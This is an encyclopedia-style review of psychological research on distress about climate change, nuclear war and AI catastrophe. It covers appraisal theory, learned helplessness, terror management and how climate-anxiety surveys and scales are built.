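# Distress about climate change, AI catastrophe and other global risks, and how people cope with it

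## What it means to be distressed by a global risk

A global risk is a danger that could harm people across much of the world, such as climate change, nuclear war or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Most people first learn of these dangers from the news, school or conversation, and many say that what they learn frightens them. Psychologists began surveying public reactions to the atomic bomb soon after 1945. In recent years they have written far more about reactions to climate change, while research on reactions to AI has barely begun.

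Two questions recur in this work. The first is whether knowing about a global risk causes distress, or whether people who were already distressed are more likely to dwell on it. The second is whether people find the knowledge easier to bear when they believe they can influence the outcome. Public advice often assumes that this belief helps. *Hope, despair and transformation* (Fritze, Blashki and colleagues, 2008), an early paper on climate change and mental health, reproduced guidance from the Australian Psychological Society that urged people to remember how much they could personally do. The paper adds that having something to do helps people move from despair to a sense of empowerment, and cites no study for this. The claim may well be right, but it needs evidence that having something to do causes the change.

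### Three routes from climate change to mental health

Fritze and colleagues separated three ways in which climate change can affect mental health. The first is direct exposure to a flood, fire or storm, which can leave survivors with post-traumatic stress or depression. The second is social and economic disruption, which works more slowly, as when a long drought ruins a farm and the family loses its income and then its neighbours. The third, and the only one that bears on whether knowledge causes distress, is awareness of climate change as a threat to the world, which can harm people who have never experienced a flood or drought.

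Researchers label these routes differently. *Coming to terms with climate change* (Niedzwiedz, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), a glossary for health researchers, uses "indirect" for social and economic disruption and "overarching" for awareness. But *Eco-anxiety and climate-anxiety linked to indirect exposure* (Jarrett, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), a review of 90 studies, uses "indirect" for awareness.

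The routes also overlap. Niedzwiedz and colleagues note that people who have lived through a flood grow anxious when heavy rain returns. That anxiety is partly memory and partly anticipation. Jarrett and colleagues left out studies of groups such as farmers and the inhabitants of low-lying atolls to separate awareness from the other routes. This makes the comparison cleaner but omits many of the people for whom the knowledge is most pressing. The routes are easier to separate for nuclear war and AI catastrophe. Very few living people have been through a nuclear attack and nobody has been through an AI catastrophe, so fear of either is nearly always a response to information.

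### From concern to disorder

Researchers need to distinguish several states that people treat as one in everyday speech. Suppose Denise reads articles about rising seas and concludes that climate change is a grave threat and that her government should do much more about it. Concern is this kind of judgement about the world. Denise still sleeps as well as ever and rarely thinks about climate change between elections.

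A few months later, she keeps thinking about it on the bus and wondering what will happen to the coast where her sister lives. This is worry, which is repeated thinking, mostly in words, about what may go wrong. Worry is unpleasant, but it may prompt her to prepare. If the thoughts start to bring dread, low mood or tension, she is distressed. Researchers often measure psychological distress with general questions about mood, strain and sleep that don't mention any global risk, and then look for a link between the answers and worry about the risk.

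Distress becomes impairment when it interferes with daily life. Denise lies awake, makes mistakes at work and avoids friends who have small children. To diagnose a disorder, a clinician must also find that the symptoms match published criteria. Generalised anxiety disorder, for example, involves uncontrollable worry that persists for months. Climate anxiety is not itself a diagnosis, so if Denise received one, it would be for an anxiety disorder or depression, with climate change as a main theme.

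Most people who are concerned about a global risk never become impaired. In *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,087 British adults. Average concern was moderate, at 3.34 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 37% answered "never" to all six items on climate anxiety, which covered trouble with sleep, concentration, work and enjoying time with friends. Still, each extra point of concern was associated with about two and a half times the odds of having mild anxiety rather than none.

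### Names for the feelings

Climate anxiety is anxiety or worry about climate change. "Eco-anxiety" is an older and broader term that covers all kinds of environmental damage. Accounts differ on who coined it. *Psychological impact of climate change emergency* credits Glenn Albrecht, an Australian environmental philosopher, who described a chronic fear of environmental doom. Others credit Véronique Lapaige, a public-health researcher, with coining it in 1997. "Eco-distress" is broader still and includes grief, guilt and anger as well as anxiety. It has no obvious inventor, but clinicians such as those at Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists have adopted it, perhaps because it sounds less like a diagnosis.

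Glenn Albrecht coined "solastalgia" for a kind of homesickness people feel when their home surroundings deteriorate while they still live there. Ecological grief is mourning for lost species, ecosystems or landscapes, and Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis gave the term its usual definition in 2018. Existential anxiety comes from an older, philosophical tradition. The theologian Paul Tillich, in *The Courage to Be* (1952), divided it into anxiety about death, about meaninglessness and about guilt. News of a global risk might provoke it, but a person can feel it with no particular catastrophe in mind.

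Studies of "climate anxiety" are hard to compare because the term is used loosely. Clara Kühner, a psychologist at the University of Leipzig who led a 2025 analysis of 94 studies, uses it for any anxiety or worry about climate change (Dunne, 2025, *What is 'climate anxiety'?*). The scale that Wolstenholme and colleagues used is much stricter and mainly measures impairment. Someone who worries about climate change but functions normally would have climate anxiety by the broad definition and might have none by the strict one.

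### Kinds of perceived influence

Perceived influence covers any belief that one's own or a group's actions can affect the outcome. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out an action and that it will have an effect. Denise has it if she thinks that she can replace her gas boiler and that this will cut her emissions. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can reach its goal, for instance that Denise's neighbours can win better flood defences. Internal political efficacy is the belief that one is competent to take part in politics, and external political efficacy is the belief that the political system responds to citizens. Denise could have the first without the second if she is confident speaking in public but thinks that no minister will listen.

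Which outcome a person hopes to influence also matters. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food. Activists believed that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody could survive one. Survivalists believed that people could survive a nuclear war but that citizens could not prevent one, and they reported little worry although they thought war was likely. A questionnaire with a single item on "control" would not clearly distinguish these two outlooks.

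These beliefs may all be mistaken. A person can take comfort in an action that changes nothing, or despair while belonging to a campaign that is about to succeed. What people can actually do also differs between risks. Fritze and colleagues thought that citizens could do more about climate change than about nuclear war, because they could act usefully on climate change at every level from the household to international politics.

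### Illness or fitting response?

Psychologists disagree about how far to treat climate anxiety as a health problem. Kühner, in her interview with Dunne, objects to treating it as a disease that needs a cure. She calls it "a normal healthy reaction to an actual threat" and would rather give people more ways to turn it into action. Other critics worry that when doctors treat the fear, they locate the problem in the patient and draw attention away from governments and emissions. Niedzwiedz and colleagues describe this criticism and share some of it. They fault Albrecht for classing solastalgia as an "illness", since that risks turning an appropriate emotion into a symptom. They also discuss a proposed alternative, "environmental moral distress", which ties the anguish to wrongs such as a government abandoning its climate promises.

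Those who take a clinical view of climate anxiety start from its symptoms, such as the panic attacks, lost appetite and repetitive thoughts that some people have described in interviews. *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* treats eco-anxiety as generally adaptive, but warns that severe, debilitating worry could develop into an anxiety disorder, most plausibly generalised anxiety disorder. On this view, a therapist who dismissed such symptoms because the climate really is changing would fail the patient.

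The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kühner agrees that anyone whose climate anxiety disturbs sleep or daily functioning needs mental-health support. The open questions are where to draw the line and what to offer people whose anxiety falls short of it. *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* contains two possible tests. Anxiety is excessive under the first if it is far out of proportion to the actual threat, and clinically significant under the second if a person cannot control it and it interferes with sleep, work or social life.

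It is hard to judge whether distress about a global risk is proportionate. A therapist can tell someone with a phobia that the spider in the bath is harmless, but there is no agreed amount of fear that suits several degrees of warming. With AI, experts disagree about how large the danger is. It is easier to judge whether distress interferes with a person's life, because that doesn't require settling how serious the risk is.

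Whether a fear is warranted is therefore a separate question from whether it is harmful. A cancer patient may have good reason to be afraid and still lose sleep every night. Someone else may wrongly believe that an asteroid will strike next year but rarely think about it. Evidence linking climate anxiety to poor sleep does not show that anxious people exaggerate the danger, and their fear may harm them even if the danger is real. A therapist could help Denise sleep without disputing any facts about sea levels.

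### The same questions about nuclear war

Psychologists asked similar questions about nuclear war in the 1980s. After reviewing more than 50 studies, Fiske concluded that the typical American adult expected a nuclear war to bring total destruction, did not expect to survive it, and seldom worried about it. Beardslee (1986), in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, found serious fear among many young people in several countries. No study had shown that the threat caused serious psychiatric harm, but no large study had examined the question. In surveys he reviewed from Finland and Toronto, young people who felt they had some influence were more anxious about war than those who felt they had none. This is hard to reconcile with the usual advice that feeling able to make a difference eases anxiety. Research became scarcer after the Cold War. Kause, Fischer and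 colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, screened 18,505 records and found 256 suitable articles from the decades since. They saw renewed interest in the subject but no coherent research community.

### What each kind of study can show about cause

A cross-sectional study measures everything at one time, so it can show that two things go together but not which came first. Fiske cited cross-sectional work in which people with more nuclear anxiety also had lower self-esteem and used more drugs. She observed that fear of war might have made them vulnerable, or that people who were vulnerable for other reasons might have fixated on the bomb. The second possibility is called reverse causation. Something else, such as an anxious temperament, could also have caused both the nuclear anxiety and the other problems.

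It is similarly hard to tell whether feeling influential affects people's distress or distress affects how influential they feel. If people who feel influential are calmer, the belief may have calmed them, or low mood may have made everyone else see politics as hopeless. If they are more distressed, fear may have led them to join a campaign, which then made them feel capable.

A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once, which helps to show what came first. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004), in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, questioned Finnish adolescents in the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991 and again in 1995. They excluded those who reported using mental-health services in 1991 or earlier, and analysed 626 people. Of those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week, 42% later scored high enough on a general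 questionnaire to suggest a common mental disorder, compared with 24% of those who reported no such fear. The odds of such a score were still about twice as high after adjusting for general anxiousness and immature ways of handling painful feelings.

The fear came before the 1995 symptoms, so those symptoms cannot have caused it, but an earlier problem could have caused both. The researchers could not rule this out because they had not given the same questionnaire at the start. They excluded people who had sought help, but others may have been struggling without it. Poikolainen and colleagues accept that the fear may only be a sign of some underlying vulnerability, which is a more cautious position than their title. Studies that measure both worry and distress several times can go further, by testing whether a person's distress rises after a period when they worried more than usual. This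 removes the influence of stable temperament, but not of events such as a job loss that might raise both.

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to watch a frightening film, to read that action works, or to get something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in temperament, politics and everything else, so a clear difference afterwards is good evidence that the film or message caused it. *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war broadcast on American television in 1983, shows why a comparison group is needed. According to research that Fiske reviewed, viewers reported more hopelessness about nuclear war afterwards, and so did people who had not watched. Anyone who had questioned only the viewers would have blamed the film, but the publicity around it was a likelier cause. This comparison was not an experiment, because people chose whether to watch.

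Experiments also have limits. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to ten years of knowing about climate change, and it would be wrong to keep frightening people to see what happened. They can test the effect of one more film or article, usually over a short period and on people who already know about the risk. A message meant to convince people that they have more influence may fail to do so, or may cheer them up simply because it is good news.

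## Theories of threat, control and coping

Most theories about awareness and influence come from research on illness, everyday stress or electric shocks. They differ on whether knowing about a danger is enough to distress someone and whether feeling able to influence it helps.

Suppose Denise has a colleague called Martin. They have read the same articles and are equally convinced that rising seas threaten the coast, where both have family. Denise believes she can affect what happens by campaigning for flood defences and lower emissions, while Martin believes nothing he does will make any difference.

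### Appraisal and coping

Richard Lazarus, an American psychologist, set out the basis of appraisal theory in 1966 and later developed it with Susan Folkman. He defined stress as a relationship between a person and their environment, rather than as an event or a bodily reaction. In his definition, as given in Folkman's encyclopedia entry *Stress* (2020), the person judges this relationship to be personally significant and to tax or exceed their resources for coping. The same news can therefore be stressful for one reader and not for another.

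In *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter*, Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues (1986) divide this judgement into two parts. In primary appraisal, a person considers whether she has anything at stake, such as her health, her self-respect or the safety of someone she loves. In secondary appraisal, she considers whether she can change the situation or has to accept it, find out more or hold back from acting. Together these appraisals determine whether she sees the situation mainly as a threat, which could bring harm or loss, or mainly as a challenge, which she could master or gain from.

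Denise and Martin have the same things at stake, so they differ only in secondary appraisal. Denise is more likely to see a challenge and Martin a threat. According to this theory, knowing about a risk distresses people when they have something to lose and doubt that they can manage. Believing that they have some influence should usually reduce the distress. The theory also explains how someone can be concerned without being distressed, since a person may think that sea-level rise is grave but see nothing of their own at stake.

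In this theory, coping means whatever people think or do to manage demands that strain their resources. Denise uses problem-focused coping when she writes to her council about the sea wall, because she is trying to change the source of the stress. Martin uses emotion-focused coping when he turns off the news or talks to a friend, because he is trying to manage the feeling. In earlier research by Folkman and Lazarus, middle-aged adults used both kinds in over 98% of the stressful episodes they described. They used more problem-focused coping when they thought they could change the situation and more emotion-focused coping when they thought they could not.

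Folkman and colleagues deliberately avoided treating problem-focused coping as the better kind, though writers on climate anxiety sometimes do. They counted an effort as coping whether or not it succeeded, and their theory made no specific prediction about which kind leads to better outcomes. Their questionnaire has an item for people who did something they did not expect to work, just to be doing something. Some of Denise's campaigning may be like that. Martin may cope well even though the problem remains, since people can be satisfied with how an episode went if they feel they managed it as well as could be expected.

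In the 1986 study, 75 white married couples in California described the most stressful event of the previous week in each of five monthly interviews. Most such events end, but the sea will keep rising for the rest of Denise's life. Folkman later turned to severe, long-lasting stress and added meaning-focused coping, in which people find purpose, trust or grounds for hope while accepting that the threat is real. Maria Ojala, a Swedish researcher, has studied this kind of coping in young people worried about climate change.

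### Learned helplessness

Martin's outlook resembles learned helplessness. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier developed the idea as graduate students in the 1960s, and now think they had it backwards. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) describe how their view changed in *From helplessness to controllability*.

Other students in Seligman and Maier's laboratory had noticed that dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks in a different box, though they only had to jump over a low barrier. Seligman and Maier wanted to know whether the shocks themselves or the lack of control had caused this. They gave one group of dogs a panel that ended each shock when pressed. Each dog in a second group received exactly the same shocks as a dog in the first but could not end them. A third group received no shocks. Later, only dogs that had lacked control failed to learn to escape.

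Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. They defined control by comparing two probabilities:

P(outcome | action) and P(outcome | no action)

An animal has control over an outcome if at least one action it could take would change the outcome's probability. Suppose the coast has a 40% chance of flooding if Denise stays at home. Acting alone, she might reduce that to 39.9999%, while a campaign of many thousands of people might reduce it to 35%. Martin is nearly right about what one person can do, but Denise may be right about what a group can do. If so, collective efficacy is a more realistic source of comfort than self-efficacy.

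In the original theory, harm comes from the expectation that action is useless. Martin knows about climate change and believes that he can't affect it, so the theory would predict that he becomes passive. The expectation could also spread to problems that he could solve, such as a dispute at work. A later version adds that it matters how people explain their failures. Lumen Learning's *Regulating Stress*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a student who does badly and decides that she isn't smart, never will be and is bad at nearly everything. People who habitually explain bad outcomes this way are more prone to depression. Martin blames governments and oil companies, not himself, so this version gives less reason to expect him to become depressed.

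Experiments on rats later led Seligman and Maier to reverse their explanation. Baratta and colleagues report that prolonged shock by itself strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which produces the passivity and fear. When a rat can end the shocks by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects that it has control and inhibits those cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats still turned the wheel but later behaved as though they had never had control. Activating it in rats that had no control led them to escape normally later. An early experience of control also protected rats from the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later.

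In the newer view, passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and experience of control protects against it. Martin may lack the protection that Denise gained when her group won a new sea wall, rather than having learned that he is helpless. Her success might also help her bear the parts of climate change that she can't affect. Baratta and colleagues therefore recommend that therapists build up a sense of mastery.

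The findings from these rats are hard to apply to Denise. A rat feels the shock stop as soon as it turns the wheel, while a climate campaigner may wait decades for any sign of success. Reading about a danger is also much milder than being shocked repeatedly. Even in male rats, control did not change the release of stress hormones. In female rats, it gave no protection under the usual procedure, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit.

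### Controlling the danger or the fear

Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening health messages persuade some people and backfire with others. She applied it to environmental and technological risks in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

According to the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial, she gives it no further thought. Witte gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. American officials urged people to test their homes. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but the public did little because they did not feel threatened.

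If the threat seems serious, people go on to judge efficacy. Witte uses "self-efficacy" narrowly, for the belief that one can carry out an action, and "response efficacy" for the belief that the action will work. As long as efficacy seems to outweigh the threat, people try to control the danger, for example by putting on sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. Once the threat seems to outweigh efficacy, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the message as manipulative. Witte calls the point at which this happens the critical point.

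Denise and Martin perceive the same threat, so the model predicts that they will react equally strongly but in different ways. Denise goes to a meeting about the sea wall, and Martin changes the channel when the news turns to melting ice. More alarming news would motivate Denise only up to her critical point. Past that point, she too would start changing the channel, unless she also came to feel more capable.

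Witte places nuclear reactor accidents and fallout from nuclear weapons among the hazards that people find highly threatening and feel unable to affect. She expects people who live beside a reactor to control their fear by denying the danger, ignoring it or protesting angrily. It is odd to class protest with denial here, because residents can't make a reactor safe themselves, and pressing those who can may be the most effective way for them to reduce the danger. It is obvious which actions address the danger of skin cancer, but people disagree about which ones address a global risk, so a researcher who applies the model to global risks has to take a side.

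Witte designed the model to predict whether people act on a warning, and its implications for distress are less clear. A serious threat combined with low efficacy should frighten people at first, but avoidance and denial serve to reduce that fear. Martin may therefore tell a researcher that he feels fine, because he has stopped thinking about the sea. Denise, who has to keep thinking about it to campaign, might report more distress.

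### Terror management

Martin's habit of changing the channel might also have to do with death. Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski based on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, starts from the fact that people know they will die. In *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II*, Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues (1990) argue that this knowledge could cause paralysing terror, and that culture protects people from it in two ways. A shared worldview offers people meaning and the hope of living on, either literally in an afterlife or symbolically through something that outlasts them. Self-esteem, which comes from meeting the standards of that worldview, assures them that they have earned a place in it. In *Why do people need self-esteem?*, Pyszczynski, Solomon and colleagues argue that people seek self-esteem mainly for this protection.

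News of a global risk reminds people of death, and the theory predicts that such reminders make people defend their worldview more strongly. Denise's campaign might comfort her even if it had no effect on the sea, because it makes her a respected member of a movement that will outlast her. Martin could get the same comfort from his church or from being a good father, so perceived influence is only one of several sources of protection. But a global catastrophe could weaken all of them, because it might destroy the families, nations and movements through which people hope to live on.

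Greenberg and colleagues tested the theory on 46 Christian students. Half wrote about their own death, and then all rated two fictitious fellow students, one Christian and one Jewish, on a scale of general liking. Students who had not written about death rated the Christian student at 27.7 and the Jewish student at 28.9. Students who had written about death rated them at 30.3 and 26.5. In earlier experiments by the same group, writing about death had no measurable effect on mood or bodily arousal. So the theory does not predict that Denise and Martin will feel worse after reading about the sea, and a questionnaire about distress would be a poor test of it.

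Several later attempts to repeat such findings have failed. Klein and colleagues (2022) organised Many Labs 4, in which 21 laboratories repeated a well-known terror management experiment with more than 2,000 people. The average effect was close to zero. FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the result as a failure and reports that the team could not reproduce the finding "under any conditions". *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two further failed attempts, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States, to show that thoughts of death increase patriotism.

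The older literature may also be missing unfavorable results. According to the blog Replication Index, hardly any of the published effects are below zero. If the true effect were small, some small studies should have found an effect in the wrong direction by chance, so researchers may have left those studies unpublished. One part of the theory has stronger support. In *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories tested 3,447 people and confirmed that reminders of death bring thoughts of death to mind. There is much less reason to believe that people then defend their worldview.

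Some writers on AI still rely on the theory. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that most people will dismiss warnings of human extinction from AI because the warnings remind them of their own mortality. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, jobs and children were the most effective themes and extinction the least. The result fits the theory, but people may have found extinction unlikely or remote. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves suggest that it is too far from anyone's experience to feel real.

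### Tillich's three anxieties

Terror management theorists trace anxiety to death. Paul Tillich, in *The Courage to Be*, identified two other sources. He first distinguished anxiety from fear, which has an object, such as an illness or a flood, that a person can face or avoid. Anxiety has no such object because it comes from the awareness that one's existence is limited and insecure.

Each of Tillich's three forms of anxiety has a partial and a total version. Fate threatens a person's existence in part, through accidents and unchosen circumstances, while death threatens it completely. Emptiness is the loss of a particular belief or purpose, and meaninglessness is the loss of whatever gave meaning to the rest. Guilt is feeling that one has fallen short, and condemnation is feeling that one has failed altogether as a person. Martin might feel all three about the sea. He may think about dying,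 wonder why he is still paying into a pension, and regret the flights he took in his twenties.

Tillich regarded these anxieties as part of being human, not as symptoms of illness, so practical protections such as sea walls cannot remove them. He also thought that people try to turn anxiety into fear because fear has a particular object, which, as EBSCO's summary of the book explains, the mind can deal with. This idea resembles reverse causation, in that people who were already anxious may find in climate change something definite to fear.

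His scheme also suggests that perceived influence will affect the three anxieties differently. Denise's campaign can do little about her mortality, but it may give her both a sense of purpose and more to feel guilty about.

Researchers have found it hard to measure these anxieties separately. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, asked 300 people in Saudi Arabia about all six of Tillich's terms in connection with AI. The share reporting each ranged from 79% for emptiness to 96% for fear of death. Such high figures for such different states probably reflect a general unease about AI, and they don't show that nearly everyone in the country is seriously distressed by it.

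### When influence brings guilt

Tillich wrote that each person must answer for "what he has made of himself", and the responsibility account applies a similar idea to global risks. If Denise believes that her efforts reduce the danger, then taking an evening off means choosing to leave the danger slightly greater. She could always do more, so she has no obvious point at which to stop. If the coast floods, she will ask herself whether she did enough, while Martin, who thinks nothing would have helped, has less to blame himself for.

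This is compatible with appraisal theory. The stakes that Folkman and colleagues asked about included losing one's self-respect and appearing unethical. Denise's belief in her own influence gives her a better chance of protecting her family, but it also puts her self-respect at stake. She may feel less afraid than Martin but more guilty, and which of them is more distressed overall will depend on which difference is larger. A study that measures only anxiety could find that influence helps but miss the added guilt.

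The best-known evidence that control can be a burden is weak. In 1958 Joseph Brady and colleagues published an experiment on pairs of monkeys in which one monkey could press a lever to postpone electric shocks for both. These "executive" monkeys developed ulcers and their partners did not. But Brady had given the lever to the monkeys that pressed it most readily, and they may have been more prone to ulcers anyway. When Jay Weiss later assigned rats to the two roles at random, those with control generally had fewer ulcers. However, guilt is central to the responsibility account, and none of these animals could feel guilty.

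### When distress produces the belief

The theories so far treat perceived influence as a cause of how people feel. Hornsey and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for motivated control*, suggest that how people feel can also change how much influence they think they have. They wanted to explain why studies had found that people who felt more able to combat climate change also felt more threatened by it, when theories of coping imply that they should feel less threatened.

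One possible explanation is that committed environmentalists are likely to hold both beliefs. Hornsey and colleagues proposed another, which they call motivated control. Feeling both threatened and helpless is unpleasant, and people can escape the helplessness by coming to believe that they, or people acting together, can do something. The belief is then partly a response to fear. Hornsey and colleagues reported support for this from a survey of Australians and an experiment on Americans. *Evidence for motivated control?*, by Hanss, Ogunbode and colleagues, proposed that the belief in turn encourages people to act, though its evidence is correlational.

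Under motivated control, the belief can still help. Suppose Denise's distress was 8 out of 10 when she first read about the sea, and fell to 6 after she came to believe in the campaign. Her neighbour has never worried about the sea or wondered whether he could affect it, and his distress is 2. A survey of the two would show that the person who feels influential is more distressed, even though the belief made her feel better. Either this or the responsibility account could explain why the young people in Finland and Toronto who felt they had some influence over nuclear war were also more anxious about it.

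Fear can also make people feel less capable. Innocenti, Santarelli and colleagues (2023), in *How Can Climate Change Anxiety Induce Both Pro-Environmental Behaviours and Eco-Paralysis?*, argue that climate anxiety lowers self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to handle problems, and leaves some people in "eco-paralysis", a passive hopelessness that others may mistake for apathy. Among 394 adults in Italy, those with more climate anxiety did more for the environment overall. But they also had lower general self-efficacy, and people with lower self-efficacy did less for the environment. The study was cross-sectional, so the low self-efficacy may have come before the anxiety.

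Their finding does not necessarily contradict that of Hornsey and colleagues, who asked about the ability to combat climate change, not the ability to handle life's problems in general. Denise could become more convinced that her campaign will work while feeling less able to cope with other problems in her life.

| Theory | When awareness causes distress | What perceived influence does | Denise, who feels influential, and Martin, who does not |
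|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal theory | When people have something at stake and doubt that they can manage | Makes a threat look more like a challenge | Martin is usually more distressed, but may cope well in other ways |
| Learned helplessness, original version | When people expect their actions to be useless | Prevents passivity | Martin gives up, perhaps on other problems too |
| Learned helplessness, revised version | When adversity is prolonged and people have no experience of control | Protects people if it comes from experience of control | Denise is more resilient if she has had real successes |
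| Extended parallel process model | When a serious threat outweighs efficacy, until avoidance reduces the fear | Leads people to tackle the danger instead of their fear | Denise acts; Martin avoids the subject and may report less distress |
| Terror management theory | Reminders of death provoke defence of a worldview, often without conscious distress | Helps only as a source of meaning or self-esteem | No difference if Martin finds meaning elsewhere |
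| Tillich's scheme | When a risk brings out anxiety that is part of being human | May ease meaninglessness and deepen guilt | They may differ more in the kind of anxiety than in the amount |
| Responsibility account | When people feel they should be doing more | Adds guilt and strain | Denise feels guiltier and may be more distressed overall |
| Motivated control | Takes the distress as its starting point | Results from distress, and may then relieve it | Denise's belief may be a product of her fear |

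## Surveys of how many people are distressed

Estimates of how many young people feel anxious, worried or distressed about climate change run from 18% to 90%. *Scoping review* (Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz, 2026) found this spread across 51 studies of more than 251,000 people under 25. Some of it may reflect real differences between countries, but much of it comes from differences in the questions. Some researchers counted everyone who was at least somewhat concerned, while others counted only people whose feelings about the climate got in the way of their lives.

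### What the climate questionnaires measure

Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia, two American psychologists, published the Climate Change Anxiety Scale in 2020, and 16 of the studies in the review used it. The full scale has 22 items, which *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* describes in four groups. Eight items cover cognitive and emotional difficulties such as nightmares, crying and poor concentration. A typical one is "Thinking about climate change makes it difficult for me to sleep". Five cover functional impairment, such as being unable to enjoy time with friends or finish work. Three cover personal experience of climate change, and six cover behaviour such as recycling. Researchers generally use only the first 13 items to measure anxiety.

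People usually answer each item from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always"), which gives a total between 13 and 65 or an average between 1 and 5. Researchers have not agreed on a score at which anxiety becomes a problem. The British study *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025) splits the range of averages into thirds, called mild, moderate and severe, with "moderate" starting at 2.34. Someone who answers "never" to every item scores 1.00 and so counts as having mild climate anxiety. The Australian study *Mental health after compounding natural hazard exposure in New South Wales* treats a total of 21 or more, an average of about 1.6, as a sign of mild to moderate distress. A person with a total of 25 would be above the Australian study's cutoff but in the British study's lowest band.

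It is also unclear how many things the scale measures. In *On the Measurement of Climate Change Anxiety*, Mouguiama-Daouda, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) set out to compare three models, in which the 13 items form one, two or four groups, a group being a set of items that people tend to answer alike. If there is only one group, it makes little sense to report emotional and functional impairment separately.

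The scale misses much ordinary distress. According to *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale*, it appears to capture only the more severe or impairing levels of anxiety. The 13-item short version also leaves out guilt. The full version mentions guilt about wasteful behaviour, but groups it with recycling among the items that most researchers drop. A study that uses the short version could therefore miss the guilt that the responsibility account predicts in people who feel influential.

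The Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale, which Teaghan Hogg and colleagues published in 2021, is somewhat broader. People report how often certain problems have bothered them over the past two weeks when thinking about climate change and other global environmental conditions. They answer from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the 13 items give a total between 0 and 39. *Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety* gives examples from the scale's four parts:

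- Affective symptoms, such as feeling nervous or on edge
- Rumination, such as being unable to put future environmental problems out of one's mind
- Behavioural symptoms, such as trouble sleeping
- Anxiety about personal impact, such as worrying about what one's own habits do to the planet

A study of the scale's Polish version, *Measuring Eco-Anxiety*, quotes another item on personal impact, about anxiety over one's responsibility to help. Denise might score on these items even if she had no other symptoms. But the scale has no subscale for grief or anger, and because it also covers pollution and species loss, a high score may not be about the climate.

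The Hogg scale shares the phrase "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" with the general screening questionnaire for anxiety and depression that Ogunbode and colleagues used. People taking the Hogg scale should report the feeling only if it comes with thoughts about the environment, but someone who is on edge all day may find that hard to judge. Eco-anxiety scores could therefore include general anxiety.

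### Why a single question gives higher figures

Pollsters usually ask a question such as "How worried are you personally about climate change?" rather than using a 13-item questionnaire. *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety* includes this question among its worry items. A person can truthfully answer "very worried" because she thinks the problem is very serious, even if she hasn't thought about it for a month. Pollsters also have to decide which answers to count, and adding "moderately worried" to "very worried" can raise the figure by tens of percentage points.

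The level of distress a survey finds depends on which questionnaire it uses. In one of the studies that Rodney-Wolf and colleagues reviewed, Innocenti and colleagues gave several questionnaires to 250 Italian pupils aged 14 to 18. The pupils' average score on a ten-item scale of climate worry was 20.1, a quarter of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. They averaged about a sixth of the way up the Hogg scale and a tenth of the way up the Climate Change Anxiety Scale.

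Worry and impairment also seem to affect different people. *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety* found that people who knew more about climate change worried more about it but scored lower on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale. The studies that Rodney-Wolf and colleagues list show a similar split by social position. Surveys of worry or general climate distress in Canada, Norway, Sweden, Germany and the United States found more of it in better-off or better-educated groups. Studies that used one of the two anxiety scales in Spain, Brazil and Australia found more anxiety among people who were poorer or lived in poorer areas. Perhaps education convinces people that the risk is serious, while hardship makes any worry harder to manage. The gender difference is more consistent, with girls and women scoring higher on both kinds of measure in many studies.

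### The ten-country survey of young people

The most widely quoted figures on climate anxiety come from *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 each from Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of those surveyed, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 84% were at least moderately worried. More than half reported each of six feelings: sadness, anxiety, anger, powerlessness, helplessness and guilt. Three-quarters thought the future was frightening, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily life.

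Kantar, a market-research company, sent out the invitations in May and June 2021. Avaaz, which campaigns for government action on climate change, paid for the survey. The survey included the same number of people from each country, so Finland counts as much in the overall figures as India, which has about 250 times its population. The 59% is therefore an average of ten national samples, not an estimate for the world's young people. People who answer online surveys in India or Nigeria are also likely to be more urban and better educated than most people their age.

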